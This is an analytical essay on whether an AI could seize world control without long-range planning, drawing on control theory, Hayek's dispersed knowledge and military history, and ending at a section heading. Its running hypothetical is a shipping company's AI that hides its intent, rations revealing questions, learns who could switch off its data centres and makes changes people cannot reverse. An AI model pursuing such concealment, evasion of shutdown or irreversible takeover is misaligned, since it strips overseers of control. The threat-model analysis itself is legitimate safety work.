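Balancing a stick on one's palm shows how reaction time limits feedback. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) derives a limit that applies to any controller, whether a brain or a machine. In the worst case, the controller amplifies sensing errors by a factor of at least $e^{\tau p}$, where $\tau$ is the reaction time and $p$ is the rate at which a small tilt grows. People take about 0.3 seconds to react, so the factor is about 2.6 for a 1.5-metre stick and about 20 for a 15-centimetre stick, which topples faster. Better reasoning cannot lower this limit unless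 it also shortens the reaction time.

Where the person looks also matters. Leong and Doyle report that balancing a long stick while looking at a low point on it, with a cap blocking the view of the top, is much harder than balancing a short stick while watching its tip. Some points on a stick can appear still while the stick is moving. The shipping company's AI could make the same mistake if it judged its standing with a ministry by how many of its recommendations the minister accepted, because that number might not change until the week the ministry replaced the AI.

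### How much the controller has to see

Feedback can work with very rough observations. According to the data-rate theorem, a controller can hold a system steady only if it receives more than $\log_2 a$ bits of information per step, where $a$ is the factor by which the error grows each step. An error that doubles requires more than one bit per step, and one that grows fivefold, like the pinball's at each bounce, requires more than about 2.3. Each bit halves the range in which the error might lie, while each step stretches that range by a factor of $a$, so with too few bits the range keeps growing and the controller can't hold the system steady.

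Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved that a controller receiving one message per step from a fixed list needs a list of at least $\lfloor a \rfloor + 1$ messages. That is three if the error doubles each step and six if it grows fivefold. The three messages could be "far left", "near the middle" and "far right". If the error lies between −3 and 3, the controller learns from the message which third of that range the error is in, and can cancel all but at most 1 of it. The remainder doubles to at most 2, and the next disturbance adds at most 1. The error therefore stays within 3 when these crude messages arrive on time, though it can reach 15 with perfect measurements that arrive three steps late.

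Kostina and colleagues also allow for rare disturbances of any size. Their controller regularly checks whether the error has left the expected range. If it has, the controller stops making corrections and searches larger and larger ranges until it finds the error again. This keeps the average error bounded as long as huge disturbances are rare enough, but any single error can still be arbitrarily large. An improviser could handle surprises the same way only if it could survive losing track of its situation for a while.

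When errors grow in several independent directions, the bits of feedback needed to control them add up. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) gives the standard formula for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes, and cautions that the formula does not automatically give the threshold for other systems. An AI trying to steer a dozen governments at once would presumably need enough feedback to track all of them.

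A controller that observes well can still fail if it cannot tell what its own actions will do. In *Control Capacity*, Ranade and Sahai (2017) study a controller whose corrections have a randomly varying effect. If the aim is to keep the average squared error from growing without limit, their formula implies that a controller facing an error that doubles at each step can succeed only if the standard deviation of a correction's effect is less than about 58% of its average effect. For an error that grows fivefold at each step, the figure is about 20%. An adviser whose suggestions sometimes persuade a minister and sometimes provoke the opposite action could fail this test even while observing every reaction perfectly.

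These results can only illustrate how control might work in social conflict, because nobody has measured how fast political errors grow or agreed on a scale for them, and some of the disturbances come from opponents who react to the controller. The theorems do prove that control doesn't always require long-range prediction, and that intelligence cannot make up for every shortage of timely information.

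### Looking a few steps ahead

Waiting to react to a disturbance is wasteful when a controller could have predicted it. Robots and power systems often use model predictive control, in which the controller plans the best next few steps, carries out only the first, observes the result, and plans again. Stockfish similarly searches again from every new position.

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020) prove in *The Power of Predictions in Online Control* that this simple method is close to the best possible for linear systems with known rules and exact short-range predictions. The benefit of each additional step of foresight shrinks exponentially. Later corrections wipe out most of the effects of today's action, so the distant future has little bearing on what to do now. The foresight needed to keep the method's total loss within a fixed amount of that of a controller that knows the whole future grows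 only with the logarithm of the task's length. A task of a million steps takes roughly twice as much foresight as a task of a thousand. This holds even if an adversary chooses the disturbances, provided their size is limited.

Inaccurate forecasts change how far ahead it is best to plan. *On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions* (2021) shows that the harm from a forecasting mistake shrinks exponentially the further into the future the mistake lies. But a longer plan can still be worse. *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (2025) compared plans of 10 to 100 steps and found that 20 steps worked best with the noisiest forecasts.

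These results weaken the argument that an AI would need to outthink everyone over long horizons. If it could keep correcting its course, it might achieve a lot with modest foresight. However, Yu and colleagues assume that the controller has enough influence to steady the system. Whether an AI would have that much influence in a struggle for world domination is a large part of what people disagree about.

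### Small pushes and pulls

The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in 1985 that chaotic motion is generally neither predictable nor controllable. He thought the mathematician John von Neumann had been wrong to believe that small pushes and pulls in the right places could make any unstable motion stable. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* (Dubé and Després, 2000) describes how Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke revived von Neumann's idea in 1990.

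Their method relies on the fact that a chaotic system passes close to a great many repeating patterns. It would follow any one of them forever if nothing disturbed it, but the slightest error makes it drift away. The controller chooses a pattern and learns how the system behaves nearby. It waits until the system comes close, then changes one setting slightly so that the next step lands on the pattern or on a path that leads back to it. After that, the system needs only tiny corrections to stay on the pattern.

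A simple chaotic rule shows how small the corrections can be. The rule repeatedly replaces a number $x$ between 0 and 1 with $r\,x(1-x)$, where $r$ is 4. If $x$ is exactly 0.75, it stays there, but a small distance from 0.75 doubles at every step. If $x$ reaches 0.751, raising $r$ to about 4.0107 for one step brings it back almost exactly to 0.75.

The smaller the changes a controller is allowed to make, the longer it must wait to act. If it may change $r$ by no more than 0.01, it can act only when $x$ is within about 0.001 of 0.75, and $x$ takes roughly 700 steps on average to get that close. If the limit is 0.1, the wait falls to about 70 steps. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015), a review of the field, mentions slow convergence as a drawback of controlling a system with such small changes.

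Force can also make up for poor foresight. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) describes a controller that keeps a chaotic model on one side of its butterfly-shaped path by repeatedly planning and nudging. Small nudges are enough when the controller plans further ahead, because chaos amplifies them, but it has to push harder when it plans over a shorter time. This supports the view that general-purpose resources can substitute for prediction, at least where a larger push is available and has a known effect.

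*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to a simulated tropical cyclone. Every hour for 72 hours, the controller received noisy observations rather than the storm's true state, made a one-hour forecast, and removed water vapour near the sea surface where the forecast suggested this would weaken the storm most. The storm weakened in every version except the one with the most tightly restricted interventions. Each intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with around 100,000 in an earlier study of cooling the ocean.

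The simulated controller had very good observations, though, and could move its interventions instantly, which Sawada and colleagues say would be difficult in practice. The interventions were also still large in another sense, since they amounted to cutting evaporation from the sea surface by about 25–50%.

One reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argued that someone who knows a chaotic system precisely can steer it with only a weak influence. Another replied that an agent can control a system only as far as it can predict it. The cyclone experiment suggests that this limit applies to each step but not to the whole task, since one-hour forecasts supported three days of control. A third reader pointed out that a small nudge may have no effect if other agents with faster feedback keep cancelling it.

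The 1990 method is also limited as a means of takeover because it can only hold a system in a pattern that the system already comes close to by itself. Markets sometimes come close to monopoly, and parliaments to deadlock, so an AI might intervene at the right moment and hold one in that state. There is much less reason to think that the world regularly comes close to being ruled by a single agent.

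Skilled pinball players avoid most of this difficulty by keeping the ball out of the chaotic regions. The shipping company's AI could likewise sign long contracts, work in countries with stable laws and stay out of wars. This is a good way to run a business, but an AI trying to control the world may not be able to avoid unpredictable situations.

### Strategy as expedients

The Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke wrote in "On Strategy" (1871) that no plan of operations extends with any certainty beyond the first contact with the enemy's main force. In the translation on the quotation site WIST, he explains that victory or defeat changes the situation so much that nobody can see past the first battle. In CNAS's *Moltke (the Elder) on Strategy* (2008), he describes strategy as "a system of ad hoc expedients" that develops an original idea as circumstances change, so the steps change while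 the goal stays the same.

Commanders in Moltke's time could choose their next move after a battle only because somebody had planned the trains long before it. A Prussian memorandum on a possible war with Austria, in the document collection GHDI, calculates how many soldiers each railway line could deliver by a particular day. With one line, Austria could assemble no more than 100,000 men from its more distant territories in time. If it could also use the Bavarian line, its whole army would reach 256,000 by the 31st day, before deducting garrisons. In 1914, according to *Railroads During Mobilization*, a German army corps usually got 20 trains a day and needed about seven days to be ready in its assembly area.

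The management researcher Henry Mintzberg found that organisations also often arrive at strategies they didn't plan. His 1978 paper *Patterns in Strategy Formation* defines strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions", so that researchers can compare what an organisation intended with what it did. He calls a strategy deliberate when it carries out a prior intention and emergent when the pattern forms along the way. The paper's cases are Volkswagen from 1934 to 1974 and the United States in Vietnam. *Tracking Strategies* follows other organisations, usually for three or four decades and in one case for a century and a half.

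Emergent strategy shows that coherent action doesn't require a detailed plan. It is weaker evidence that an agent without a plan will achieve a particular goal. The American decisions in Vietnam formed a pattern but did not produce the result the United States wanted. An observer can usually find a strategy in the decisions that preceded a success, and could probably find one just as easily in the decisions of a company that failed.

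### A thousand plans at once

An AI might combine planning with improvisation by holding many plans at once. One participant in an AI safety forum discussion observed that chess programs seem to change plans with almost every move, while human players stick with a few. People need a simple strategy they can coordinate around, but an AI with far more working memory might pursue the equivalent of a thousand plans at the same time. Another participant imagined separate plans for each country, so that a failure in one would not affect the others.

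A sceptic replied that this assumes AIs can plan with little effort. Agents built on language models might have to spend an unusual amount of effort to make good plans, and might be especially bad at recovering when plans go wrong, so the first dangerous AIs might plan less than people do. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025), a paper that came up in the discussion, gives this some support. It reports tests of a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, in a maze-like search task and a survival game. The model was told to plan before every action, at fixed intervals or never. In both tasks, it did best when it planned at intermediate intervals. In the search task, it retraced its path the most when it planned at every step.

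Training helped considerably. Paglieri and colleagues trained a model with about a ninth as many parameters to decide when to plan, and it slightly outscored the larger model in the survival game while producing 85% less text. These models are also far behind current ones, and newer agents are much better at noticing and fixing their own mistakes. The serious drawbacks of planning therefore look more temporary than lasting. But the result fits control theory in that replanning more often helps only if each new plan responds to new information and not to noise in the agent's own reasoning.

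Even if planning took little effort, a thousand plans would not be independent, because the discovery of one could make everyone look for the others. Suppose each plan has a separate 1% chance of working. If ordinary failure were the only risk, at least one would almost certainly work. But suppose each also has a 1% chance of exposing the AI, and a single exposure would end them all. The chance that none of the thousand exposes the AI is about 0.004%.

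### When improvisation works

To improvise well, an agent needs fast, accurate observations. The shipping company's AI sees freight rates within seconds and can tell whether a payment has arrived. It learns about its reputation more slowly, and people who distrust it have a reason to hide their distrust.

Relying on feedback also requires short lead times, meaning little time between deciding to build a capability and having it. The AI can start more copies of itself within minutes if it has spare hardware, but a new data centre takes years. Buying chips or hiring lawyers in advance shortens the delay when they are needed. This is one of the better arguments for gathering resources early, although the AI still has to guess which slow-to-acquire resources it will need.

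Reversible steps let an agent learn from mistakes. Suppose a project has ten stages, and each attempt at a stage succeeds 90% of the time. If the agent can repeat any stage that fails, it will eventually finish, after about eleven attempts in total on average. If one failure ends the project, the agent's chance of finishing is 35%.

Spare resources determine how large an error the agent can still correct. Suppose the controller of the doubling system can correct by at most 10 per step. Once the error passes 9, a run of bad disturbances can make it impossible to correct, and once it passes 11, even favorable disturbances cannot bring it back. With corrections of up to 100, the controller can handle errors as large as 99 whatever the disturbances. But an uncorrected error grows tenfold in a little over three steps, so having ten times the resources gives the controller only that much more time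 to notice it. Where errors grow this quickly, faster observation may help more than a much larger reserve.

Much of the AI's work in gathering resources meets all these conditions. For example, it can try a new shipping route with one vessel, see the result in weeks, and abandon the route at little cost. The AI could become very rich this way without foreseeing every step.

### Where correction comes too late

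Long construction times undo these advantages. Suppose errors in the AI's estimate of what it needs double every six months, with a fresh disturbance of up to 1 in each period. A data centre that takes two years to build arrives four periods late, so the error can reach 31. The AI has to forecast its needs unless it can redesign the building halfway through or rent capacity, which requires options that it prepared earlier or that others are willing to sell.

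Feedback is less useful for acts that cannot be tried twice. An open attempt to take control would probably give the AI its first direct evidence of how the whole world responds to one, and if it failed, the AI might have no chance to use what it learned. The AI could study past coups, run simulations or practise on smaller contests, but these would help only as far as they resembled the real event, and it would have to judge that resemblance beforehand. It would therefore still have to predict, though perhaps only whether a move will succeed, and not everything that follows.

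Gathering information can also reveal what an agent intends. An AI could ask a general whether they would carry out an unlawful order, but the general would then know that it was interested in the answer. It could instead rely on indirect evidence, such as old speeches and colleagues' opinions, but this is less accurate and often out of date. An AI that wants to stay hidden therefore has to limit how often it asks its most useful questions, which become more revealing as it gets closer to acting.

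The AI could try to avoid a single decisive act by making only small changes that it can undo if people object, but people can usually undo them too. If the AI starts scheduling a port's traffic, the port can return the job to its staff the next morning, but not a few years later, when those staff have left. To gain lasting control, the AI must eventually make changes that nobody else can reverse, and it may not be able to reverse them itself if they turn out to be mistakes.

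## How scattered local knowledge is obtained

To correct its course, the shipping company's AI has to know what is happening in a particular port or ministry this week. Somebody there usually knows already. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) based a famous argument against central planning on facts of this kind. He accepts that a panel of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but an economy also runs on dispersed knowledge, meaning facts about particular people, places and moments that no single mind or database holds. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by finding cargo for tramp steamers, which sail without a fixed schedule and would otherwise travel half empty. The shipper can do this without any special theory by knowing which ships have room.

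A central office can't simply collect these facts in the form of statistics, because compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may determine what someone should do. The facts also go out of date. Suppose a local fact has a constant chance of changing and lasts ten days on average. A report that takes five days to reach headquarters will still be true about 61% of the time, and one that takes twenty days only about 14%. Hayek concludes that the "man on the spot" has to make the decisions that depend on such facts, or at least cooperate actively with whoever makes them.

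An agent with plenty of money and many copies of itself has better prospects against dispersed knowledge than against chaos. In a chaotic system, even far better measurements add only a little foresight. With dispersed knowledge, somebody at a port already knows which crane is broken, and a thousand more informants can cover roughly a thousand more places.

### Knowledge that is hard to move

People have some knowledge they can't pass on, even when they want to. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called it tacit knowledge and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. The manager is reacting to the owner's posture, the rhythm of his speech and differences from earlier meetings, but couldn't list these cues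 if asked.

Other knowledge is easy to put into words but expensive to move. In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994), von Hippel, an innovation researcher at MIT, calls information sticky when it is costly to acquire, transfer and use in a new place. Tacit knowledge is one kind. He found that people tend to solve a problem at the site that holds the sticky information. If several sites hold some of it, the work may move back and forth between them. When that becomes too expensive, people sometimes split the problem into parts that each need information from only one site, or they spend money to make the information less sticky. The shipping company's AI could plan the voyages and let the harbour staff assign the berths, or it could pay for sensors on every crane.

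### Reading prices

Prices are the easiest source of local knowledge to use. In Hayek's best-known example, tin becomes scarcer because somebody has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has disappeared. The price rises, and people worldwide use less tin without knowing which of the two happened. The AI can read that price within seconds, at almost no cost and without revealing anything to anyone. This suits an agent without a plan particularly well, because it can check the prices of thousands of goods it never expected to need.

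But a price change doesn't show its cause. A manufacturer who only has to save tin doesn't need to know the cause, but an agent trying to influence a government often does. If insurance for ships calling at a port becomes more expensive, the cause could be a strike, storm damage or fear of a coup, and each calls for a different response. Prices also don't cover some facts at all, such as whether a general would obey an unlawful order.

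### Hiring people and buying firms

The AI can hire people with local knowledge that prices don't reflect. They can stay where they are and make the local decisions themselves, so they don't have to pass that knowledge on to the AI. Salaries are a minor expense for a company with forty billion dollars, but recruiting takes weeks or months, and choosing the right person also requires some local knowledge.

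Money can partly make up for poor judgement in choosing advisers. Suppose ten applicants claim to understand a country's customs service, and three of them do. If the AI hires one at random, it has a 30% chance of finding one who does. The chance of getting at least one rises to 71% with three hires and 92% with five. The AI then has to work out which adviser to believe, perhaps by waiting a few months to see whose shipments clear. Hiring five also means that five people know what the company has been asking about.

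Buying a firm brings in a whole team with its suppliers, records and habits, so the buyer doesn't have to know beforehand which employee matters. Investors do this on a large scale. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) reports that private-equity "add-on" deals, in which an investor attaches another firm to one it already owns, rose from 43% of all buyouts in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020. They now include businesses as local as optometrists and car washes. An acquisition usually takes months, may need a competition authority's approval, and reveals the buyer's direction to owners, lenders and regulators. Employees whose knowledge made the firm worth buying can also resign.

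### Copies on the spot

The AI could put a copy of itself in every port office and supplier's warehouse instead of collecting local knowledge centrally. Hayek proposed leaving decisions to the people who have the local knowledge, but those people have interests of their own. A copy that still shared the AI's goal could make local decisions without that drawback. Hayek's argument is therefore weaker against an AI that can be in many places at once than against a planning board that has to collect all its information in one place.

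Starting a copy is quick, but getting it access to the phones, cameras and meetings takes longer because somebody has to grant that access. People may also speak less freely once they know the copy is there, and it lacks the bank manager's years of earlier meetings.

Pooling everything the copies hear can make beliefs less accurate. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a society in which people repeatedly average the opinions of those they listen to, while an AI averages opinions across the population and feeds the result back. If the AI updates quickly, it learns from opinions it has just shaped, and practically no way of weighting people's views reliably improves their beliefs. Separate local AIs, each trained on people informed about one topic, improve learning, but replacing them with a single global AI leaves people worse informed about at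 least one topic.

People in this model receive new information only once, at the start, so the model doesn't cover copies that keep observing the world for themselves. The shipping company's AI could still make the same mistake if ministers in a dozen countries repeat its advice back to it and it counts them as twelve independent confirmations.

### Recording work as people do it

Recordings can capture some of what workers can't explain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to AI systems that learn from the logs of vehicle fleets or extract rules of thumb from transcripts of skilled people at work. Even much simpler technology moved decisions to the centre. In the 1980s, headquarters at Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came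 to decide what each store stocked.

The equipment costs money, but time is the greater obstacle. A year of recordings covers one rainy season and perhaps none of the emergencies in which an experienced worker is most valuable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call such rare cases the long tail and list them among the reasons some decisions may stay local. Workers can also see the cameras, and may work differently in front of them or ask why the company wants the footage.

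The Cosmos Institute essay argues that recordings can never fully capture the bank manager's judgement, because somebody has to decide what to record, and that decision already relies on the judgement they hope to copy. This seems too strong. Polanyi thought that schooling in the theory of the motorcar could not replace a driver's skill, and self-driving cars now perform very well. The essay replies that driving is mostly seeing and moving, which is much less ambiguous than reading people's intentions. If so, the obstacle is a matter of degree, and more data or better learning could reduce it. A more lasting limit is that recordings of how the manager judged past clients contain no facts about a new client.

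### When the buyer is too large

Prices reflect what many people know because each person trades freely and acts on their own knowledge. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) notes in its summary of Hayek that this depends on competition and property rights. An AI that grows large enough starts to damage this source of knowledge.

Suppose the AI buys half of all electrical transformers. It raises its orders by 20%, which raises total demand by 10%, and the price goes up by 20%. If each 1% rise in price increases supply by only 0.5%, the AI's own orders explain the whole price increase. If each 1% rise increases supply by 1%, they explain only half of it, and the rest is because transformers have become scarcer for some other reason. A small buyer would not have to separate these causes, because its own orders barely affect the price. The AI could vary its orders at random to learn how supply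 responds, but this costs money, and suppliers who recognise their largest customer may quote it special prices.

Coercion does more harm. *AI Can't Replace Free Markets*, from the free-market advocacy site Human Progress, argues that people under a planner may hoard or barter to stay out of the system, making the planner's data unreliable. *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (Davidson, 2024) argues that planning inside a company works only because outside markets supply it with prices. A company that bought up its whole industry would have no outside prices to compare its own costs with.

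The economist Oskar Lange, one of the planners Hayek was answering, proposed that a board set official prices by trial and error, revising them when shortages or surpluses appeared. An AI could do this far faster than a board. The method would work best for goods that people already know. Sony's surveys in the late 1970s found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway. There was little demand for a survey to find until people could buy one. A dominant AI could try out new products too, but it would lose the discoveries that independent firms make by acting against its judgement.

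The AI could also deplete local knowledge without coercing anyone, just by giving good advice. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models an economy in which people who work to understand their own situation also add a little to shared knowledge. If AI advice becomes accurate enough, and people readily cut back their own efforts, the economy can settle into a state where that shared knowledge has vanished. Port staff who used to investigate late shipments would ask the AI instead, leaving it less and less to learn from them.

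### Does AI favour the centre?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI will shift decisions towards headquarters, in companies and in society. Their model has a headquarters and $N$ local managers, who might run the cafés of a chain. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort by $\lambda$. A manager working alone could realise a share $\alpha$ of the value that the same effort would have in partnership with headquarters. Headquarters can process information about only $K$ of the cafés. If the managers are alike and headquarters can obtain their local knowledge, central ownership is certain to produce more when

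$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right).$$

Suppose there are a hundred cafés and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If headquarters can process only 20 of them, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by about 7.6 before centralisation is sure to be better. If it can process all 100, a multiple of about 1.5 is enough.

The result reverses if headquarters can't obtain the managers' knowledge. A café is worth nothing in this model without the knowledge of how to run it, so headquarters gains no leverage from owning the building. A manager who owns the building has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. An AI that buys a firm but can't keep or copy its staff is in the same position as headquarters.

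As evidence, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite the four largest firms' share of US retail sales, which has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. But most of that rise came before capable AI, and a large firm can still leave decisions to its branches. Earlier research by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, which *The Headless Firm* (2026) cites, found that information technology had led firms to decentralise.

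The economist Avi Goldfarb observes in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that a franchise chain's headquarters often has the tacit knowledge, such as skills in marketing and managing supplies that are hard to write down, while its manual already spells out many of the local decisions. AI could then give café owners what headquarters knows and let them leave the chain. Similarly, if an AI is seeking control, other people with comparable AI can use the same methods to copy its knowledge.

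Davidson's more fundamental objection is that some knowledge arises only when people act in a market, whereas AI stands outside the market and calculates in advance. That describes a planning computer well but fits the shipping company's AI poorly, since that AI charters ships, negotiates with customers and loses money when it is wrong.

AI's successes in mathematics don't show whether it can obtain scattered local knowledge. Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* points out that mathematics, like chess, has fixed goals and no hidden knowledge. The company has an interest in local knowledge staying valuable, because it sells AI that customers can adapt to their own work, but its point about mathematics is sound.

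In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026), a computer planner had an average welfare loss of 0.11 in test economies, compared with 0.27 for the better of two simulated markets. This result is little help in explaining how scattered local knowledge is obtained, because the planner could see which industries supplied which, while the market's firms couldn't. In one typical test economy, about 41% of industries also had no firm. Fernández Salguero states that the result does not establish that planning is superior.

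### How much knowledge does domination take?

Hayek was asking how a society can make the best use of its resources, but an AI seeking control may tolerate waste. One reader of the Cosmos Institute essay accepted its argument but thought it set too high a bar, since planners who are far from perfect could still do far more than they do today. Another reader wrote that the case against total central planning doesn't rule out a dramatically more centralised society. An AI could let shopkeepers set their own prices, which would preserve the price signals it needs, and reserve a few large decisions for itself.

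This reply is probably right about the amount of knowledge, but much of what remains is harder to get. To prevent challenges, the AI would have to know which officers would resist it, which engineers could switch off its data centres, and what a rival government had decided in private. Hayek's shipper will sell news of a half-empty steamer because both sides gain, but an opponent of the AI gains by staying silent or lying. Offering more money for secrets also attracts people who invent them. The AI could manage without this knowledge only if it were strong enough to prevail whoever resisted.

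### Factories in an unfamiliar country

If the AI decides to build refrigerated containers in a country where the company has never worked, it can get land prices, wages, electricity tariffs, the tax code and satellite pictures of every industrial estate within a week. Its copies can read twenty years of local newspapers in an afternoon, and a law firm can explain how companies usually get a building permit. All this might cost a million dollars, and the lawyers and consultants would learn that a foreign company was interested.

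Other things would take about a year to learn, such as which steel supplier still delivers when the roads flood, how inspectors apply a vaguely worded safety rule, and which foreman the other workers listen to. The AI could learn about three towns at once by opening a small workshop in each, but it would still have to wait for the rainy season to see which suppliers deliver. Buying a local manufacturer might save months if the owner will sell and the foremen stay, though the owner would know far more than the AI about the business's problems.

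Some knowledge would not be for sale. A family that controls the only good road to the port may refuse to deal with foreigners at any price. A veteran inspector may be unable to explain how to recognise an unsafe factory, although the AI can hire the inspector to visit its own factories. Nobody can reliably tell the AI how the government will treat the company once it employs a tenth of the province, because the ministers have never had to decide. The AI would have to grow the company to that size to find out.

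## What wars and conquests show about resources and outcomes

Wars are the best-documented attempts to turn money, people and equipment into control over somebody who resists. If these resources converted easily into control, the richer side would nearly always win, and the shipping company's AI would mainly have to get rich. Governments that start wars presumably think they have enough resources to win, and they are often wrong. The political scientists Lindley and Schildkraut found that the side that started the war won 55% of 79 large wars between states from 1815 to 1991. That side won 43% of the 47 wars since 1900 and 33% of the 23 since 1945, which implies that it won roughly 70% of those before 1900. They conclude that governments increasingly misjudge their chances and report that relative power is often a poor guide to who will win.

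### Counting soldiers, money and skill

Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that the outcome of a war depends less on the amount of resources an army has than on force employment, the doctrine and tactics with which it uses them. Scholars who try to predict winners usually start with population, economic output, military spending or troop numbers, and Biddle calls these standard measures "no better than coin flips at predicting real military outcomes". Modern weapons kill soldiers who cross open ground in a mass, so an army has to spread out, use cover, keep reserves, and make infantry, armour and artillery work together in small units. An army that lacks these skills loses soldiers before it can benefit from their numbers.

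Such skill is hard to buy. Chenoweth, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Conventional and Interstate Warfare*, point out that it requires thousands of junior officers who can make their own decisions, and superiors who trust subordinates they cannot watch. Copies of one AI might trust each other more easily, but they would need machines or people to command.

Rotte and Schmidt's *On the Production of Victory* (2002), however, analyses battles from 1600 to 1973 and finds that having more troops remained crucial throughout. This conflicts with Biddle's view less than it seems to, because Rotte and Schmidt study the forces that met in battle, while the measures Biddle criticises mostly describe whole countries. Recruiting, training, arming and transporting an army all happen before it reaches the battlefield, so most of the conversion of resources into military force is over by then.

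How far quality can replace numbers depends on the kind of fighting. Chenoweth and colleagues illustrate this with two models by the engineer Frederick Lanchester. Let $A$ and $B$ be the sizes of two armies, and $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$ the effectiveness of each of their soldiers. If everyone can see and aim at an enemy, army A wins when

$$\alpha_A A^2 > \alpha_B B^2.$$

If both sides fire blindly into an area, the numbers of soldiers are no longer squared, and A wins when $\alpha_A A > \alpha_B B$. Suppose A has twice as many soldiers, but each of B's is three times as effective. A wins with aimed fire because its numerical advantage is squared to 4, which is more than 3. With blind fire the advantage is only 2, so B wins. A force facing a hundred times its own number would need soldiers 10,000 times as effective to match it with aimed fire, and 100 times as effective with blind fire.

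Neither model allows for reinforcements or for people who stop fighting, yet most wars end because one side stops fighting. According to Chenoweth and colleagues, the median participant in wars between states since 1816 lost only 4.5% of its forces. Fighting changes both sides' estimates of who would win, until one of them prefers a bad settlement to more war. Much of the effect of military resources therefore depends on what the opponent believes about them. An AI that conceals its strength gives up this effect, since people won't surrender to a force they don't know about.

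Beckley (2010), in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, agrees that some armies fight much better than others, but attributes most of the difference to their economies. In hundreds of battles from 1898 to 1987, the side with the richer, more developed economy usually fought more effectively per soldier. After Beckley controlled for development, culture and education made no significant difference, and democracy seemed to make armies fight worse. So skill may decide battles, as Biddle argues, with rich economies producing most of that skill.

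A later article by Beckley, *The Power of Nations* (2018), argues that GDP and population mislead because they are gross measures that ignore a country's liabilities. A large population produces a lot but also consumes a lot. Beckley multiplies GDP by GDP per person as a rough measure of what is left over. If two countries have the same GDP but one has three times as many people, the more populous one scores a third as much.

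The shipping company's AI has liabilities too. It has to pay for the electricity its copies use and the data centres it leases, and most of the forty billion dollars it manages belongs to somebody else. Its net resources, in Beckley's sense, might be a small fraction of that amount.

Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, doubts that any single total can measure national power, because different kinds of power don't add up. When Nigeria revised its statistical methods in 2014, its measured GDP rose by 89%, which would have nearly doubled its power in some formulas. Military spending is a similarly flawed measure, since corruption and cost overruns increase it without adding capability. Kitchen also says that agile actors, who adapt and improvise quickly, often cope better with the unexpected. This gives some support to the idea that an AI could succeed without a detailed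 plan, provided it can act as quickly as it thinks.

### Wealth without armies

*Wealth and Power*, a chapter of a 2001 book by the political scientist John Mearsheimer, distinguishes latent power from military power. Latent power is the resources a state could use to build an army, chiefly its wealth and population. Between 1840 and 1860, Britain held close to 70% of the industrial wealth of Europe's great powers, and its nearest competitor, France, never held more than 16%. Yet Britain did not dominate the continent. It saw little point in building an army to conquer the continent, because getting that army across the Channel would have been so difficult.

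The other great powers never formed a coalition against Britain, as they did against Napoleon, because Britain had no army capable of conquering them. Britain was very rich, yet it avoided provoking its neighbours for decades by not acquiring the means to conquer them. Its example may therefore offer little encouragement to an AI seeking a decisive advantage.

States also convert wealth into weapons at very different rates. By 1942, after its conquests, Germany had more than three times the economic strength of the Soviet Union. Germany spent 63% of its national income on defence and the Soviet Union spent 61%, but the Soviet Union built 24,446 tanks that year and Germany built 9,200. Relative to its economy, the Soviet Union built about eight times as many. Mearsheimer attributes the difference mainly to better organisation for mass production, and thinks American aid accounted for only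 a small part of it.

He still expects greater resources to raise the odds of winning, especially in long wars of attrition. In 1812, however, Napoleon invaded Russia with 674,000 troops against a Russian army of 409,000, and about 470,000 of his men died. The Russians kept retreating and burned what they left behind, and weather and disease caused many of the remaining losses.

Saudi Arabia is a more recent example of a rich state that could not convert its spending into victory. In 2015 it intervened in Yemen against the Houthis, a militia with about 30,000 fighters and no air force. Plithides (2025), in *Why Energy-Dependent States Lose Wars*, reports that Saudi Arabia mobilised 150,000 troops and 170 strike aircraft, had the world's fourth-largest defence budget, and expected to win within weeks. The war lasted for years, and in 2025 the Houthis still effectively governed northern Yemen.

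Plithides also studied more than 200 battles between 1970 and 2020 and found that states dependent on oil and gas income consistently suffered more casualties than their opponents, even when they spent more on each soldier. He argues that this income drives up wages and the currency, which makes other industries uncompetitive and leaves the army short of mechanics, technicians and engineers. He estimates that the loss of manufacturing accounts for at least 70% of the effect. Saudi Arabia bought 315 Abrams tanks in the 1990s and stored 200 of them because it had too few trained crews. In 1977 Libya had 1,200 modern tanks but only 600 trained tankers, enough to crew about 150 at four per tank.

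Casualties are an imperfect measure of failure, because a government can lose more soldiers and still get what it wants. But the tanks in storage are a clear case of a buyer having enough money for equipment and still lacking the engineering and crews to use it. Copies of an AI could supply some of the missing engineering, and perhaps remote maintenance advice, but they couldn't replace the crews unless someone had also built tanks that computers can drive.

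### Three conquerors with very small armies

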